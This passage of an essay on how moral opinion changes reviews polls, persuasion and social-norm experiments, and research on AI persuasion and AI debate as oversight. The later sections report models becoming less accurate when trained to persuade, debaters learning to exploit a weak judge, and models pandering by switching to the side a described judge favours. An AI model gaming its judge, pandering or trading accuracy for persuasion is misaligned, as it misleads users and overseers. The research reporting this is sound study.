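Recent American polls are harder to explain with the theory. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40 percent in 2001 to 71 percent in 2022, then fell to 62 percent in May 2026. This issue has the largest argument advantage in the global study, and Strimling and colleagues' method predicts that acceptance will rise through 2030. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* finds that the broader move toward more permissive attitudes has largely stopped or reversed, though Americans still accept most of the behaviors surveyed more than they did 25 years ago.

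The theory allows for temporary setbacks, and four years is short compared with the two decades of growth before it. But nobody has said how long a setback could last before it counted against the theory. The pattern also doesn't fit the model, whose second equation requires conservative support to rise whenever liberal support is higher. Acceptance among Republicans instead fell by 21 points, to 35 percent, while acceptance among Democrats stayed at about 81 percent. Party is only a rough stand-in for ideology, and some people may have changed parties, but the model cannot produce a drop like this. Gallup notes that the drop came as conservative leaders were attacking diversity programs. If Republicans followed those leaders, group loyalty outweighed arguments that had not changed.

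Even if arguments caused the long-term trend, that would not show that sound arguments win. Participants rated whether an appeal to fairness could support an opinion, not whether it was a good argument. The theory would also predict that a bad argument about harm would succeed. An AI debater trained on the verdicts of judges like these participants might learn to talk about harm and fairness on every question, even when something else mattered more.

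### How old arguments can produce new change

In his argument from timing, Appiah treats old arguments as a fixed background, but in the model they keep changing people's opinions because each person who changes sides can then persuade others.

The early stages of this process are easy to miss. Suppose an opinion starts with 1 percent support and its odds grow by a factor of 1.9 every ten years, as they did for acceptance of homosexuality. Support would take about 37 years to reach 10 percent, another 34 to reach 50 percent and 34 more to reach 90 percent. The arguments would raise the odds at the same rate throughout, but a historian might conclude that they had been known for a generation without effect and look for a new cause to explain the later rise in support.

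This is a real weakness in the argument from timing, but moral argument still doesn't explain all of Appiah's cases. If persuasion works at a constant rate, a change in opinion that starts slowly will also finish slowly. Suppose 10 percent of British gentlemen opposed dueling in 1700 and 50 percent did in 1840. At that rate, opposition would not have reached 90 percent until 1980, but duels stopped within a few years of 1840.

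Footbinding in Tinghsien ended even more abruptly, falling from 94 percent of girls born in 1899 to none of those born in 1919. Even if we count "none" as 1 percent, the odds of a girl having bound feet fell about fortyfold per decade. The fastest average change in the global surveys slightly less than doubled the odds.

Something else must therefore have sped up the end of these practices. One possibility is that people began to hear the old arguments much more often, which would raise d in the equations. Cheap newspapers could have spread the arguments against dueling, and the abolition society's pamphlets and petitions probably spread those against slavery.

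Conduct may also have changed suddenly after opinion had changed slowly, as Mackie's convention account allows. Arguments could then largely determine when a community was ready to stop a practice, even if a pledge or a new fashion triggered its final collapse. Appiah could also be right that honor was the final trigger. The surveys don't show which of these happened, because they record what people think of a practice and not whether they still follow it.

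### Is honor a binding concern?

If appeals to honor count as binding arguments, the theory implies that they tend to lose to individualizing arguments in the long run. Appiah's advice that reformers appeal to honor would then be risky.

None of the 21 arguments behind the surveys mentions honor, shame or respect for a person's standing. The closest is respect for authority, which is different. Collective honor probably belongs with loyalty, where the surveys' list includes "we should show love for our country." Jansson and Strimling treat it this way in their persuasion experiment, where one of the binding arguments is that America must keep its superpower status "in the eyes of the world." Kang Youwei's complaint that footbinding made China look ridiculous would count as binding for the same reason.

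Peer honor is harder to classify. Because people are equally entitled to it, a complaint that someone has denied it is close to two of the list's fairness arguments, that "we should not treat people differently" and "we should not deny someone his or her rights." British workers who felt that slavery insulted labor could have been defending their class, a binding concern, or claiming equal respect, an individualizing one. When that respect is for human dignity, it is nearly the same as fairness.

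This suggests why some appeals to honor might outlast others. An argument from national pride persuades only people who care about the nation's standing, and the other side can often use it too, as defenders of the slave trade did when they appealed to British freedom. An argument that everyone deserves equal respect could persuade nearly anybody. The existing surveys can't confirm this, because their questions are mostly about sex, family, death and protest, and nobody has asked participants to rate arguments about honor. Researchers could add such arguments to the surveys and ask about honor killing, where both sides claim honor supports them.

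## Experiments on arguments, stories and social norms in people

Unlike pollsters, experimenters can decide who hears which argument. Jansson and Strimling used an experiment to test moral argument theory's assumption about which arguments persuade whom. Moral opinions are hard to change. Feinberg and Willer (2015) note that people tend to experience their moral convictions as facts that hold for everyone, which makes political attitudes based on them especially resistant to influence.

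The 375 American participants described their values and politics and gave their opinions on nine issues, such as same-sex marriage, health care and military spending. Each then read short arguments that were either individualizing, such as appeals to fairness, or binding, such as appeals to loyalty. Individualizing arguments moved both liberals and conservatives, while binding arguments moved only conservatives. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, which arguments moved participants depended more on their values than on their political affiliation.

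This is direct evidence that arguments can change moral opinions. But Jansson and Strimling varied the values an argument appealed to, not how good the argument was, so a weak appeal to fairness might have worked as well as a strong one. They also measured opinions rather than conduct, so participants could have changed their minds without changing how they acted.

### A class on eating meat

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, studied 1,332 students in philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, to find out whether moral arguments change conduct. Cokelet and Singer expected students who studied the ethics of eating meat to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change. He had found that philosophy professors condemn eating meat much more often than other professors do, but report eating it about as often.

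In about half of the discussion groups, students read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that the pleasure of eating meat cannot justify the suffering of animals on factory farms. They then debated it for fifty minutes. They could also watch an eleven-minute video with footage from factory farms. The other groups debated an article by Singer on giving to charity. The researchers later obtained dining-card receipts for 495 of the students.

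Before the class, 52 percent of both sets of students' purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat. Afterward the share fell to 45 percent among those who had discussed meat and stayed at 52 percent among those who had discussed charity. About a week after the class, 43 percent of the meat groups agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the charity groups. Hardly anyone became a vegetarian, but many students bought meat a little less often, and the change lasted at least several weeks.

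Other results were less encouraging about the power of argument. The researchers gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant that advertised its vegan dishes. Only a third of the students used them, and in both groups only 10 percent of those who did chose something vegetarian. Students' opinions about meat barely predicted what they bought. Students who discussed Singer's article on charity were less inclined than the others to say they would avoid spending a lot on luxuries, so the article may even have backfired. They may have resented the challenge or realized how much they would have to give up.

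The experiment could not show why students bought less meat. The teaching assistants who led the discussions of meat were all vegetarians, and many students had watched at least some of the video. According to *Ethics Lesson May Hold outside the Classroom* in Scientific American, Schwitzgebel thought rational argument was the least important of the possible causes, while his coauthors gave it more weight.

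The researchers tested these explanations in a second experiment with 730 students, reported in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023). This time most of the teaching assistants ate meat, and only about half of the students saw the film. The researchers had receipts for 113 of the students and for a comparison group of 226 who had not taken the courses. The table gives the share of purchases that contained meat.

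| Group | All purchases, before and after | Purchases of at least $4.99, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, discussion and film | 30% → 21% | 51% → 37% |
| Reading and discussion only | 30% → 25% | 50% → 47% |
| No class | 31% → 30% | 52% → 53% |

The share of students who called eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37 to 54 percent overall, and the film made no detectable difference to that rise. Reading and discussion were therefore enough to change opinions. It is less certain that they changed purchases, because the fall without the film was barely significant for all purchases and could be chance for the larger ones. Students whose teaching assistant ate meat cut back about as much as those whose teaching assistant didn't, so they probably weren't just copying the teacher.

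Classmates may have had more influence. At the end of the class, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Overall, 39 percent did, but the rate varied across groups from 1 in 19 students to 11 in 14. One teaching assistant saw a student stand up and announce that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

It is also unclear how long such effects last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante taught economics students how meat affects the climate and health. Meat fell from about 58 to 54 percent of the students' purchases, then slowly returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the academic year. However, Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante later reported a longer effect in *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years* (2023).

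### Conversations with and without stories

*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) describes a case in which arguments alone failed. In 2018, canvassers for community groups in Tennessee and California went door to door to talk about unauthorized immigrants. The researchers had already recruited voters for what looked like an unrelated series of surveys, and chose at random which conversation each voter would have.

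Some voters heard arguments for more welcoming policies and answers to common misconceptions. Others had the same conversation with an exchange of stories added. The canvasser talked about an immigrant they knew, or about themselves if they were an immigrant, and asked the voter to describe a time when someone had shown them compassion. Canvassers were curious about voters' views and did not criticize them, even when those views were hostile to immigrants. A control group had a one-minute chat about something else.

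The canvassers reached 2,374 people. The conversations with stories improved attitudes toward immigrants by 0.08 standard deviations, averaged over surveys one week, one month and three to six months later. That would move a typical person from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile. Voters who had these conversations strongly supported 33 percent of the welcoming policies in the surveys, compared with 29 percent in the control group. The effect of arguments alone was 0.02 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

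The conversations with stories were also longer, averaging 11 minutes compared with 5. Kalla and Broockman doubt that the extra time explains the result, because in their next experiment a shorter conversation worked about as well as a longer one. But they acknowledge that their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a meaningful difference.

A larger problem with concluding that arguments are useless is that the successful conversations included arguments too. Nobody heard the stories alone, so the experiment shows that adding stories helped, but not that they would have worked without the arguments. A voter who had just remembered needing compassion might have listened to an argument she would otherwise have dismissed.

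The other two experiments, on attitudes toward transgender people, have the same limitation, and neither included a conversation with arguments alone. In one, canvassers in four cities reached 1,858 voters at their doors. A control group had only a brief conversation about banning plastic bags. The other voters watched a video in which a transgender woman described a restaurant manager trying to make her use the men's restroom. Attitudes improved by 0.08 standard deviations whether or not the canvasser and voter also exchanged their own stories. In the other experiment, which reached 2,637 people by telephone, attitudes improved by 0.04 standard deviations. Both effects were still present after a month, and they remained after the researchers showed participants an opposing advertisement during the surveys.

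Kalla and Broockman attribute these results to people's wish to think well of themselves. Accepting an argument can mean admitting a mistake or feeling manipulated, while a story seems less like an attempt to change someone's mind. If this explanation is right, shaming people could make them defend their views more strongly, which would be a problem for Appiah's advice to reformers. But Kalla and Broockman did not test shaming, and they acknowledge that condemnation may discourage people from acting on their prejudices. Appiah could therefore be right about conduct even if shame makes opinions harder to change.

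Stories can also contain evidence. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (2023), Kalla and Broockman distinguished several ways of using stories and found support for "perspective-getting," in which people hear about the experiences of someone from another group. A voter who hears what happened in that restaurant learns something about a rule's effects, much as Garrison learned about slavery from Douglass. But one vivid story can mislead, since the listener can't tell from it how common such events are.

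### Correcting beliefs about what others think

People can also change their behavior when they learn that their neighbors already agree with them. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, studied 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. Husbands there commonly made the final decision on whether their wives worked, and few wives had jobs outside the home. The men met in groups of thirty from the same area, and the average participant knew about half of the others in his group.

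In an anonymous survey, 87 percent of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three-quarters of them underestimated how many others in the room had agreed, even though the researchers paid for accurate guesses. The researchers then told a random half of the men the true number. Finally, each man chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service.

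Among men who did not learn the true number, 23 percent chose the service. The share was 9 percentage points higher among men who learned it, and the whole increase came from those who had underestimated their neighbors' support. Three to five months later, 16 percent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the other wives. About 6 percent had interviewed for one, compared with 1 percent. The experiment was too small to tell whether more of the informed men's wives were working.

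The researchers also worked with a survey company that was offering about 300 women a one-day job. The women could make calls from home or earn 20 percent more by interviewing people in malls. Before the women chose, the company told some of them that 82 percent of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. This raised the share who chose the mall from 18 to 33 percent, and the share who turned up there from 15 to 26 percent.

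Of these experiments, this one comes closest to Appiah's account of honor. Most of the men already thought women should be free to work, and nobody gave them a new moral argument. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude from the pattern of results that the men held back from acting on this belief because they feared losing other men's respect. When the men learned that they had less to fear, some of them acted on it.

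The experiment corrected the men's misreading of a code, whereas in Appiah's histories the code itself changed. The correction worked only because private opinion already favored women's work, and the experiment can't show whether arguments or something else had produced that opinion. If most men had privately objected, telling everyone so might have kept more women at home.

Such misreadings could help explain why some historical changes were so sudden. Bursztyn and colleagues cite research showing that in 1968 most white Americans greatly overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation. In 1792, a Briton who privately disliked the slave trade could have learned from newspaper lists of petitions that many others did too. Nobody measured what Britons believed about one another's opinions, so this explanation is a guess.

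*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* largely reproduced the Saudi finding among male and female students at King Saud University, who also underestimated support for women working. But the pattern was markedly different for questions about how a mother's job affects her family. People can therefore misjudge others' views on one question but not on a closely related one.

### How large a minority has to be

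On the convention account, reformers need to win over enough families that it becomes worthwhile for the rest to follow. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested how many people it takes to overturn a convention by creating small ones online.

Researchers put 194 people into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members paired up at random, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then added confederates who kept using a different name, whatever their partners did.

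The attempt failed in all five groups where confederates made up less than a quarter of the members. On average, only 6 percent of the other members in these groups were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, confederates made up between 25 and 31 percent of the members, and a majority adopted the new name every time. In one case, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

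A simplified version of the researchers' model shows why there is a threshold. Suppose each ordinary member remembers the last twelve names that partners used and picks the more common one, flipping a coin if there is a tie. If 21 percent of a large group always use the new name, ordinary members occasionally meet enough of them to switch, but only about 2 percent of ordinary members use it at any time, and it spreads no further. If the committed share is 25 percent, about 3 percent of the others switch at first. They spread the new name too, so its overall share rises to nearly 28 percent, then to 29 percent, and keeps growing until nearly everybody uses it.

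The confederates succeeded without giving anyone a reason to prefer their name. This supports the idea that a convention can collapse quickly without a new argument. But nobody thought using the old name was right or honorable. Centola and colleagues calculate that it would take a slightly larger minority to change a convention people had some attachment to, though they stress that 25 percent is not a universal figure.

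The Chinese anti-footbinding society covered about one person in 300. If ending footbinding required a committed minority anywhere near a quarter of the population, the society could have ended it only in places where its members were concentrated. A committed minority could also establish a harmful convention, and Centola and colleagues mention the Chinese government's use of paid commenters to steer online discussion.

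### A test of the convention account in Sudan

Female genital cutting, in which someone removes or injures part of a girl's genitals for nonmedical reasons, offers a more direct test. Mackie explained it the same way as footbinding, and development agencies spend millions of dollars a year on programs based on his explanation. Workers persuade a group of families to give up cutting, then hold a public celebration where the families declare that they have stopped. The agencies hope that other families will then expect to find spouses for uncut daughters and stop too.

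Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015), in *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*, tested this account's prediction that communities end up with either nearly all families cutting or nearly none. Suppose, as with the Zhaos and the Lins, that a marriage is worth 10 to a family, the harm to a daughter takes away 4, and families marry only those who share their practice. If a share x of families cut, a family that cuts can expect 10x − 4 and a family that doesn't can expect 10(1 − x). These are equal when x is 70 percent. Above that point, the remaining families do better to start cutting, and below it, families that cut do better to stop.

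The researchers studied about 2,300 girls starting primary school in 45 communities in Gezira state, Sudan. Parents might lie about cutting, so photographers photographed the girls' feet to check for henna. Families in Gezira put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut and at almost no other time during childhood, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. Doctors giving routine school medical exams also asked each girl whether she had been "purified," the local word for cutting.

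One community had a cutting rate of 100 percent. Rates in the others were spread between the extremes, with no gap separating high from low, and families who cut often lived next door to families who didn't.

A defender of the convention account could reply that each community might contain separate groups of families who marry only among themselves. Efferson and colleagues showed mathematically that a mix of cutting and noncutting families would still be unstable in a model where families could sort themselves into such groups. They also tested whether 2,260 adults associated drawings of cut and uncut girls with positive or negative words. Two groups with opposite norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but there was only one.

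This is strong evidence that marriage expectations were not trapping whole communities in Gezira. Some families in every community said they would refuse a marriage because of the other family's practice, so Efferson and colleagues do not claim that these expectations were irrelevant. The study covered a single period, so some communities might have been partway through a change. But if change is as rapid as the convention account predicts, we should not expect nearly all of them to have been partway through it at the same time.

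Public declarations risk attracting only families who were already willing to stop. Sonja Vogt, one of the researchers, told the University of Zurich that the remaining families may have "important private reasons for cutting." In Dewedar's article for SciDev.Net, Charles Efferson cautioned that the study did not compare interventions, so it can't show that declarations fail.

The result does not settle what happened in China. Footbinding was nearly universal in Tinghsien, as the convention account predicts, but rates in some other districts were mixed. Poor families in those districts might have married among themselves, which could explain the mixed rates, but the Sudanese study shows that this explanation needs separate evidence.

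### Small effects and long periods

Most of these experiments followed people for weeks or months, while moral revolutions take decades. Their effects look less small when compared with the changes in opinion surveys. In the global study, the odds of holding even the fastest-growing opinion rose only 1.9-fold in ten years. The second meat ethics class doubled, within a few weeks, the odds that a student would call eating factory-farmed meat unethical.

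The conversations about immigrants multiplied the odds of strong support for a welcoming policy by about 1.2. Between three and four such conversations per decade would match the fastest change in the surveys if every effect lasted and each new conversation worked as well as the one before. Those conditions are unlikely to hold because the people who are easiest to persuade change their minds first, opponents have conversations too, and at least one of the effects on meat purchases faded within a year.

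But short experiments can also underestimate the effect of an argument that a whole society hears. A student who has lunch with friends who never took the philosophy class gets little encouragement to order the vegetarian dish. The differences between groups in the pledge experiment suggest that the effect might have been larger if everyone at the table had taken the class.

Of these results, the meat experiments fit Appiah's account least well, because a familiar kind of moral argument changed conduct without any obvious change in what earned students respect. But the experiments concerned low-stakes, private choices, and the drop in purchases was modest. In Riyadh, where neighbors could see whether a wife had a job, beliefs about other people's opinions mattered a good deal. Moral argument may therefore be enough to change conduct that carries little risk of losing respect, while conduct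 that others watch closely may change only when people expect those others to approve.

None of the experiments reproduces the conditions that kept slavery legal. The participants had no fortunes at stake and no power over the people whose interests they were considering. A direct test of Appiah's theory would require changing a community's honor code and observing what followed, which none of these researchers has done.

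### Persuasion by AI systems

Language models could help separate the effects of the elements that Kalla and Broockman's conversations combined. Argyle and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can produce many versions of an argument while keeping the tone, style and format the same. Researchers could use one to compare arguments, stories and both together in conversations of equal length.

Models can also become less accurate as they become more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 percent more so. These methods worked largely by getting the models to use more information. Where they made a model more persuasive, they also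 tended to make its factual claims less accurate.

A model that makes more claims in the same few minutes may also make more mistakes, so this doesn't mean that false claims persuaded people better than true ones. But listeners didn't penalize mistakes enough to make accuracy the most persuasive strategy, and they had no second model to point out the mistakes.

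## AI debate on moral questions: theory and experiments

Debate adds a second model, which the listeners in Hackenburg's experiment did not have. If an opponent will point out a debater's mistakes, the debater has an incentive to avoid them. On moral questions, this works only if the judge can recognize a mistake when the opponent points it out.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

Consider a developer who wants a model to give good moral advice. One of the training questions is whether a teacher should report a student who cheated on an exam and needs to pass it to move up a year. Training by debate would go like this:

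1. Two copies of the model debate the question. One argues that the teacher should report the student, and the other argues that she should not.
2. A judge picks the winner. Irving and colleagues suggest an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
3. The winning copy receives a reward of 1 and the losing copy a reward of −1.
4. Software adjusts the model so that statements like the winner's become slightly more likely and statements like the loser's slightly less likely.
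5. The updated model debates the next question against a copy of itself.

Researchers call this self-play, and the program AlphaZero learned Go similarly. People don't have time to judge every debate, so Irving and colleagues proposed training another model to predict human verdicts and having it judge most debates. They assume that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, so this model could be weaker than the debaters and need less training data. Developers could check the model by having it and a person judge the same debate.

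If "report the student" wins 70 percent of the debates on this question, a copy that argues for it earns 0.4 per debate on average (0.7 minus 0.3), and a copy that argues against it loses 0.4. The model will therefore learn to open with "report the student," whether or not the teacher should report him. So the reward improves the model's moral advice only if right answers win more often than wrong ones.

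### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues hoped that right answers would win debates because lying is harder than refuting a lie. They argued that if this premise holds, two debaters who have both found their best strategies will tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

They used an example about prime numbers to explain how a limited judge could supervise much more capable debaters. Say Alice claims that there are 80,000 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. She must also say how many there are in each half of the range. Her total is wrong, so at least one of those counts must be wrong too, and her opponent Bob picks a half where it is. She then splits that half the same way, and so on. After about twenty steps they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

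Irving and colleagues proved that, with ideal debaters, a judge who can do only quick calculations could use debate to settle a very large class of problems, including who wins a game of Go under perfect play if the number of moves is limited. They presented this as an analogy, since real debaters are not ideal and real judges are not algorithms.

Language models could not yet hold a proper debate in 2018, so the first experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple image-recognition program that saw only the pixels the debaters chose to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels per image, and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four. A debater could choose misleading pixels but could not fake one. Irving and colleagues say that debate needs evidence that can't be faked, because two people can't usefully debate how a coin landed if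 neither can show the coin.

The dispute about the teacher might also narrow to something the judge can check, such as how the school punishes cheating. But it might instead narrow to whether fairness to the other students matters more than one student's future, which the judge can't check as he could a pixel or a prime number. Irving and colleagues left open whether debate could correct a judge's mistaken moral sentiments and recommended research on the question.

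### What the later proofs guarantee

The 2018 theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, which can arise when that power is limited. For example, a quick test can show that a very large product of two primes isn't itself prime, but finding its factors could take longer than anyone can wait. Alice claims that such a number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these ten claims is false but can't tell which, so he will probably pick a true one and lose the debate even though he is right.

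In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob now estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice picks a claim she thinks he has misjudged and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a claim small enough for a person to judge. If Bob gave that claim a 60 percent chance and Alice called this too low, she gains 0.4 if the person accepts the claim and loses 0.6 if not.

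In the factoring example, Bob can give each of the ten claims a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't find an estimate that is badly wrong.

The proof guarantees that an honest Alice can beat any opponent if she knows the answers to all the smaller questions and her argument doesn't depend too delicately on any of them. It also guarantees that an honest Bob can beat a dishonest Alice on average, using computing power comparable to hers. If Alice can find only delicate arguments for a true claim, the method rejects the claim, because it can't distinguish such arguments from dishonest ones. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper contained an error, which three of the paper's current authors found and corrected.

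Li and colleagues then designed a simpler method with a stronger guarantee. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of published papers on a topic support her claim, when in fact a majority do not. She must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counts as support. If Bob picks one of the papers she counts at random, he has at least a one in four chance of catching her. If she had claimed only 50 of 99 papers, a single mistake would overturn her majority, and Bob would win just by pointing this out.

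If each claim about a paper had to be broken down into smaller claims, and those broken down again, the chance of catching Alice would be at least one in 64 per debate. Two hundred debates would catch her about 96 percent of the time. Checking everything would mean judging 99 × 99 × 99 claims, or nearly a million.

This guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no method that simply accepts the judge's answers can do much better on this kind of problem.

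Both methods accept them. A human judge answers the last small question, and the proofs assume that answer is true. According to Li and colleagues, all earlier theoretical work on debate made the same assumption. The assumption is fairly harmless when the last question is whether a paper reports a certain result. When the last question is moral, the proofs guarantee only the answer that follows from the judge's own basic judgments.

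That would still be worth having, because people often overlook a fact or reach conclusions that conflict with their own principles, and a debate could expose this. The rule against delicate arguments also allows most ordinary moral reasoning. If an argument needs all three of its premises and at least one is false, Bob has at least a one in three chance of finding a false one by picking at random. But if the false premise is a moral belief that the judge shares, the judge will accept it and Alice will win.

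The proofs also assume that the judge answers each basic question the same way regardless of what the debaters said earlier, which may not be true of real judges.

### What a few wrong verdicts can do

Most of the theory is about debaters who already know how the judge decides. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) instead studies debaters who have to learn this from the judge's verdicts and never see the right answers. It shows that a small number of wrong verdicts can do a lot of damage.

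For some constructed problems, the best learner gives at most *d* wrong answers before it has learned everything, if every verdict is right. If the judge gets *k* verdicts wrong, any learner on these problems gives at least a fixed multiple of *d* × *k* wrong answers. If *d* is 10, five wrong verdicts could therefore cause roughly fifty wrong answers. Errors do much less harm to a model that learns from labeled answers, because in the long run its error rate falls to about the rate of wrong labels.

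These are worst cases, and nobody knows how close real training would come to them. Lechner and colleagues also assume that the judge is usually right. A judge with a mistaken moral view would make the same error whenever that view was relevant, so more training would not average the error out.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that even when the judge reaches the correct verdict, honest debaters can influence what else the judge comes to believe by choosing which truths to present and how to frame them.

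### Do debaters tell the judge what it wants to hear?

Most experiments test whether a judge gives good verdicts but do not use those verdicts to train a model. The exceptions that Carro and colleagues described in 2026 had mixed results. Arnesen and colleagues found in 2024 that self-play made judges more accurate. When Wells and colleagues used a weaker AI judge to train debaters on mathematics in 2026, the debaters became more accurate but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The closest attempt on moral dilemmas is by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, whose model graded its own arguments.

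In 2025 Carro and colleagues, also without training a model, tested debate on questions that have no agreed answer. They collected 300 questions, most of them short moral dilemmas. One is whether a scientist should keep working on an invention that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They put each question five times to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, then asked it again in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which none of the four models changed its answer after the rewording, and treated each model's usual answer as its belief.

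Before a debate, researchers described to each of four models a judge who would probably disagree with the model's own answer, and asked which side the model would defend. In one example, the judge was a vindictive person who approved of vigilante justice. All four models often abandoned their own answer and chose the side the judge seemed to favor, but they rarely did so when the description was left out.

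The models had instructions to win, so choosing the judge's side was a sensible way to follow them. Training by debate would give a model the same goal. But the experiment can't show whether pandering works, because the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective and did not play the person in the description.

Debate offers some protection against pandering because an opponent argues for the other side. Carro and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. Claude and Gemini switched sides more often in consultancy, where no opponent would challenge them, but the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

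### Are sincere debaters more persuasive?

In each debate, each model had three turns of about 200 words. When both sides wrote at the same time, o3 was the strongest debater, winning 80 percent of its debates against Gemini, 69 percent against GPT-4o and 61 percent against Claude.

Carro and colleagues then gave each model two Elo ratings, one for debates in which it defended its own belief and one for debates in which it argued against that belief. Elo is the system that ranks chess players by their results. All four models had a higher rating when they defended what they believed. Carro and colleagues conclude that this supports the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

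This result would support the premise if the judge had been undecided beforehand, but the judge may have agreed with the debaters from the start. Some dilemmas are easy, such as whether a court judge should take a bribe to let a guilty defendant go. If the debaters and the debate judge all thought taking bribes was wrong, the sincere side would win even if the debate judge ignored the arguments. Dropping every question on which a model wavered probably removed many of the hard ones.

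When the judge ruled on the same question many times, with different models arguing, it chose the same answer about 85 percent of the time, which also fits this explanation. Carro and colleagues also suspect that the judge's existing beliefs played a substantial part, though they did not measure those beliefs.

Carro and colleagues also had a version of GPT-5 compare individual arguments that the same model had written for and against its own belief. It rated the insincere arguments as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, so the side with the better-rated arguments tended to lose. They suggest that arguing against a belief takes more effort and produces more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people. Claude 3.5 Haiku may also have been voting partly for the conclusion it preferred. Asking for its opinion before each debate would have helped separate these explanations.

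### Speaking order and format

When debaters take turns, the second speaker can answer everything the first has said and also has the last word. Carro and colleagues ran 290 such debates for each pair of models, with each model opening half. An unbiased judge should have chosen the second speaker about 145 times. The second speaker won far more often than that in five of the six pairs.

Developers can reduce this problem by having both debaters write at the same time and showing their arguments to the judge in both orders. But a study of a more cooperative kind of debate suggests that choosing this format can itself affect moral verdicts.

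Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2026), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, selected 1,000 posts that had strongly divided commenters on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were to blame. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed each post in pairs or all together for up to four rounds. Each model could blame the poster, the other people involved, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. There was no separate judge, and no model had to defend an assigned side.

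When two models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 rarely revised its first verdict. It did so in 3.1 percent of its discussions with Claude, while Claude did so in 28.2 percent. In 1,000 discussions between GPT-4.1 and Gemini, GPT-4.1 revised its verdict in 0.6 percent and Gemini in 41.2 percent.

When the models took turns, GPT-4.1 became the most compliant of the three. Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed on 66 percent of the posts when they answered at the same time, without seeing each other's verdict. When they took turns, they agreed within one round on nearly 90 percent if Claude spoke first, but on only about 40 percent if GPT-4.1 did. GPT-4.1 therefore agreed more often after reading Claude's verdict, and Claude agreed less often after reading GPT-4.1's.

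The speaking order also affected who got the blame. GPT-4.1 tended to side with the person who had posted. When all three models took part and GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, more than 70 percent of the final verdicts cleared that person of blame. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

Models that reached agreement also began to appeal to more of the same values, such as personal autonomy or empathy. They may have persuaded each other, or a model that switched for some other reason may have borrowed its partner's justification.

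Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment only once. They also used models that are now old, and newer ones may respond differently to speaking order. Their debaters were trying to find the correct verdict rather than to win. When instructed to focus on convincing their opponent, the debaters changed their verdicts less often.

### Changing the judge's values

The judge's moral standards can matter even more than the order of speakers. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, tested this by changing the standards while keeping the debaters' starting beliefs the same. The debate was about whether free will exists, and one debater reasoned as an empiricist, who relies on observable evidence, and the other as a supernaturalist. Both debaters and the judge were OpenAI's o4-mini.

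The judge scored the two sides of each exchange separately for logic and ethics, then combined the scores using weights the researchers had set. A side won the exchange if its combined score was far enough above the other's. A debater who lost had to weaken the belief under attack.

For example, suppose a challenger scores 0.8 for logic and 0.3 for ethics, while the defender scores 0.5 and 0.7. The challenger wins by 0.3 if only logic counts, and the defender wins by 0.4 if only ethics counts. With equal weights, the challenger scores 0.55 and the defender 0.6, which may be too close to decide.

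Giovannelli and Kent ran ten debates in each of three settings. The empiricist did better when the judge considered only logic or both logic and ethics. When the judge considered only ethics, judging by duties and rights, the supernaturalist did better despite making similar arguments.

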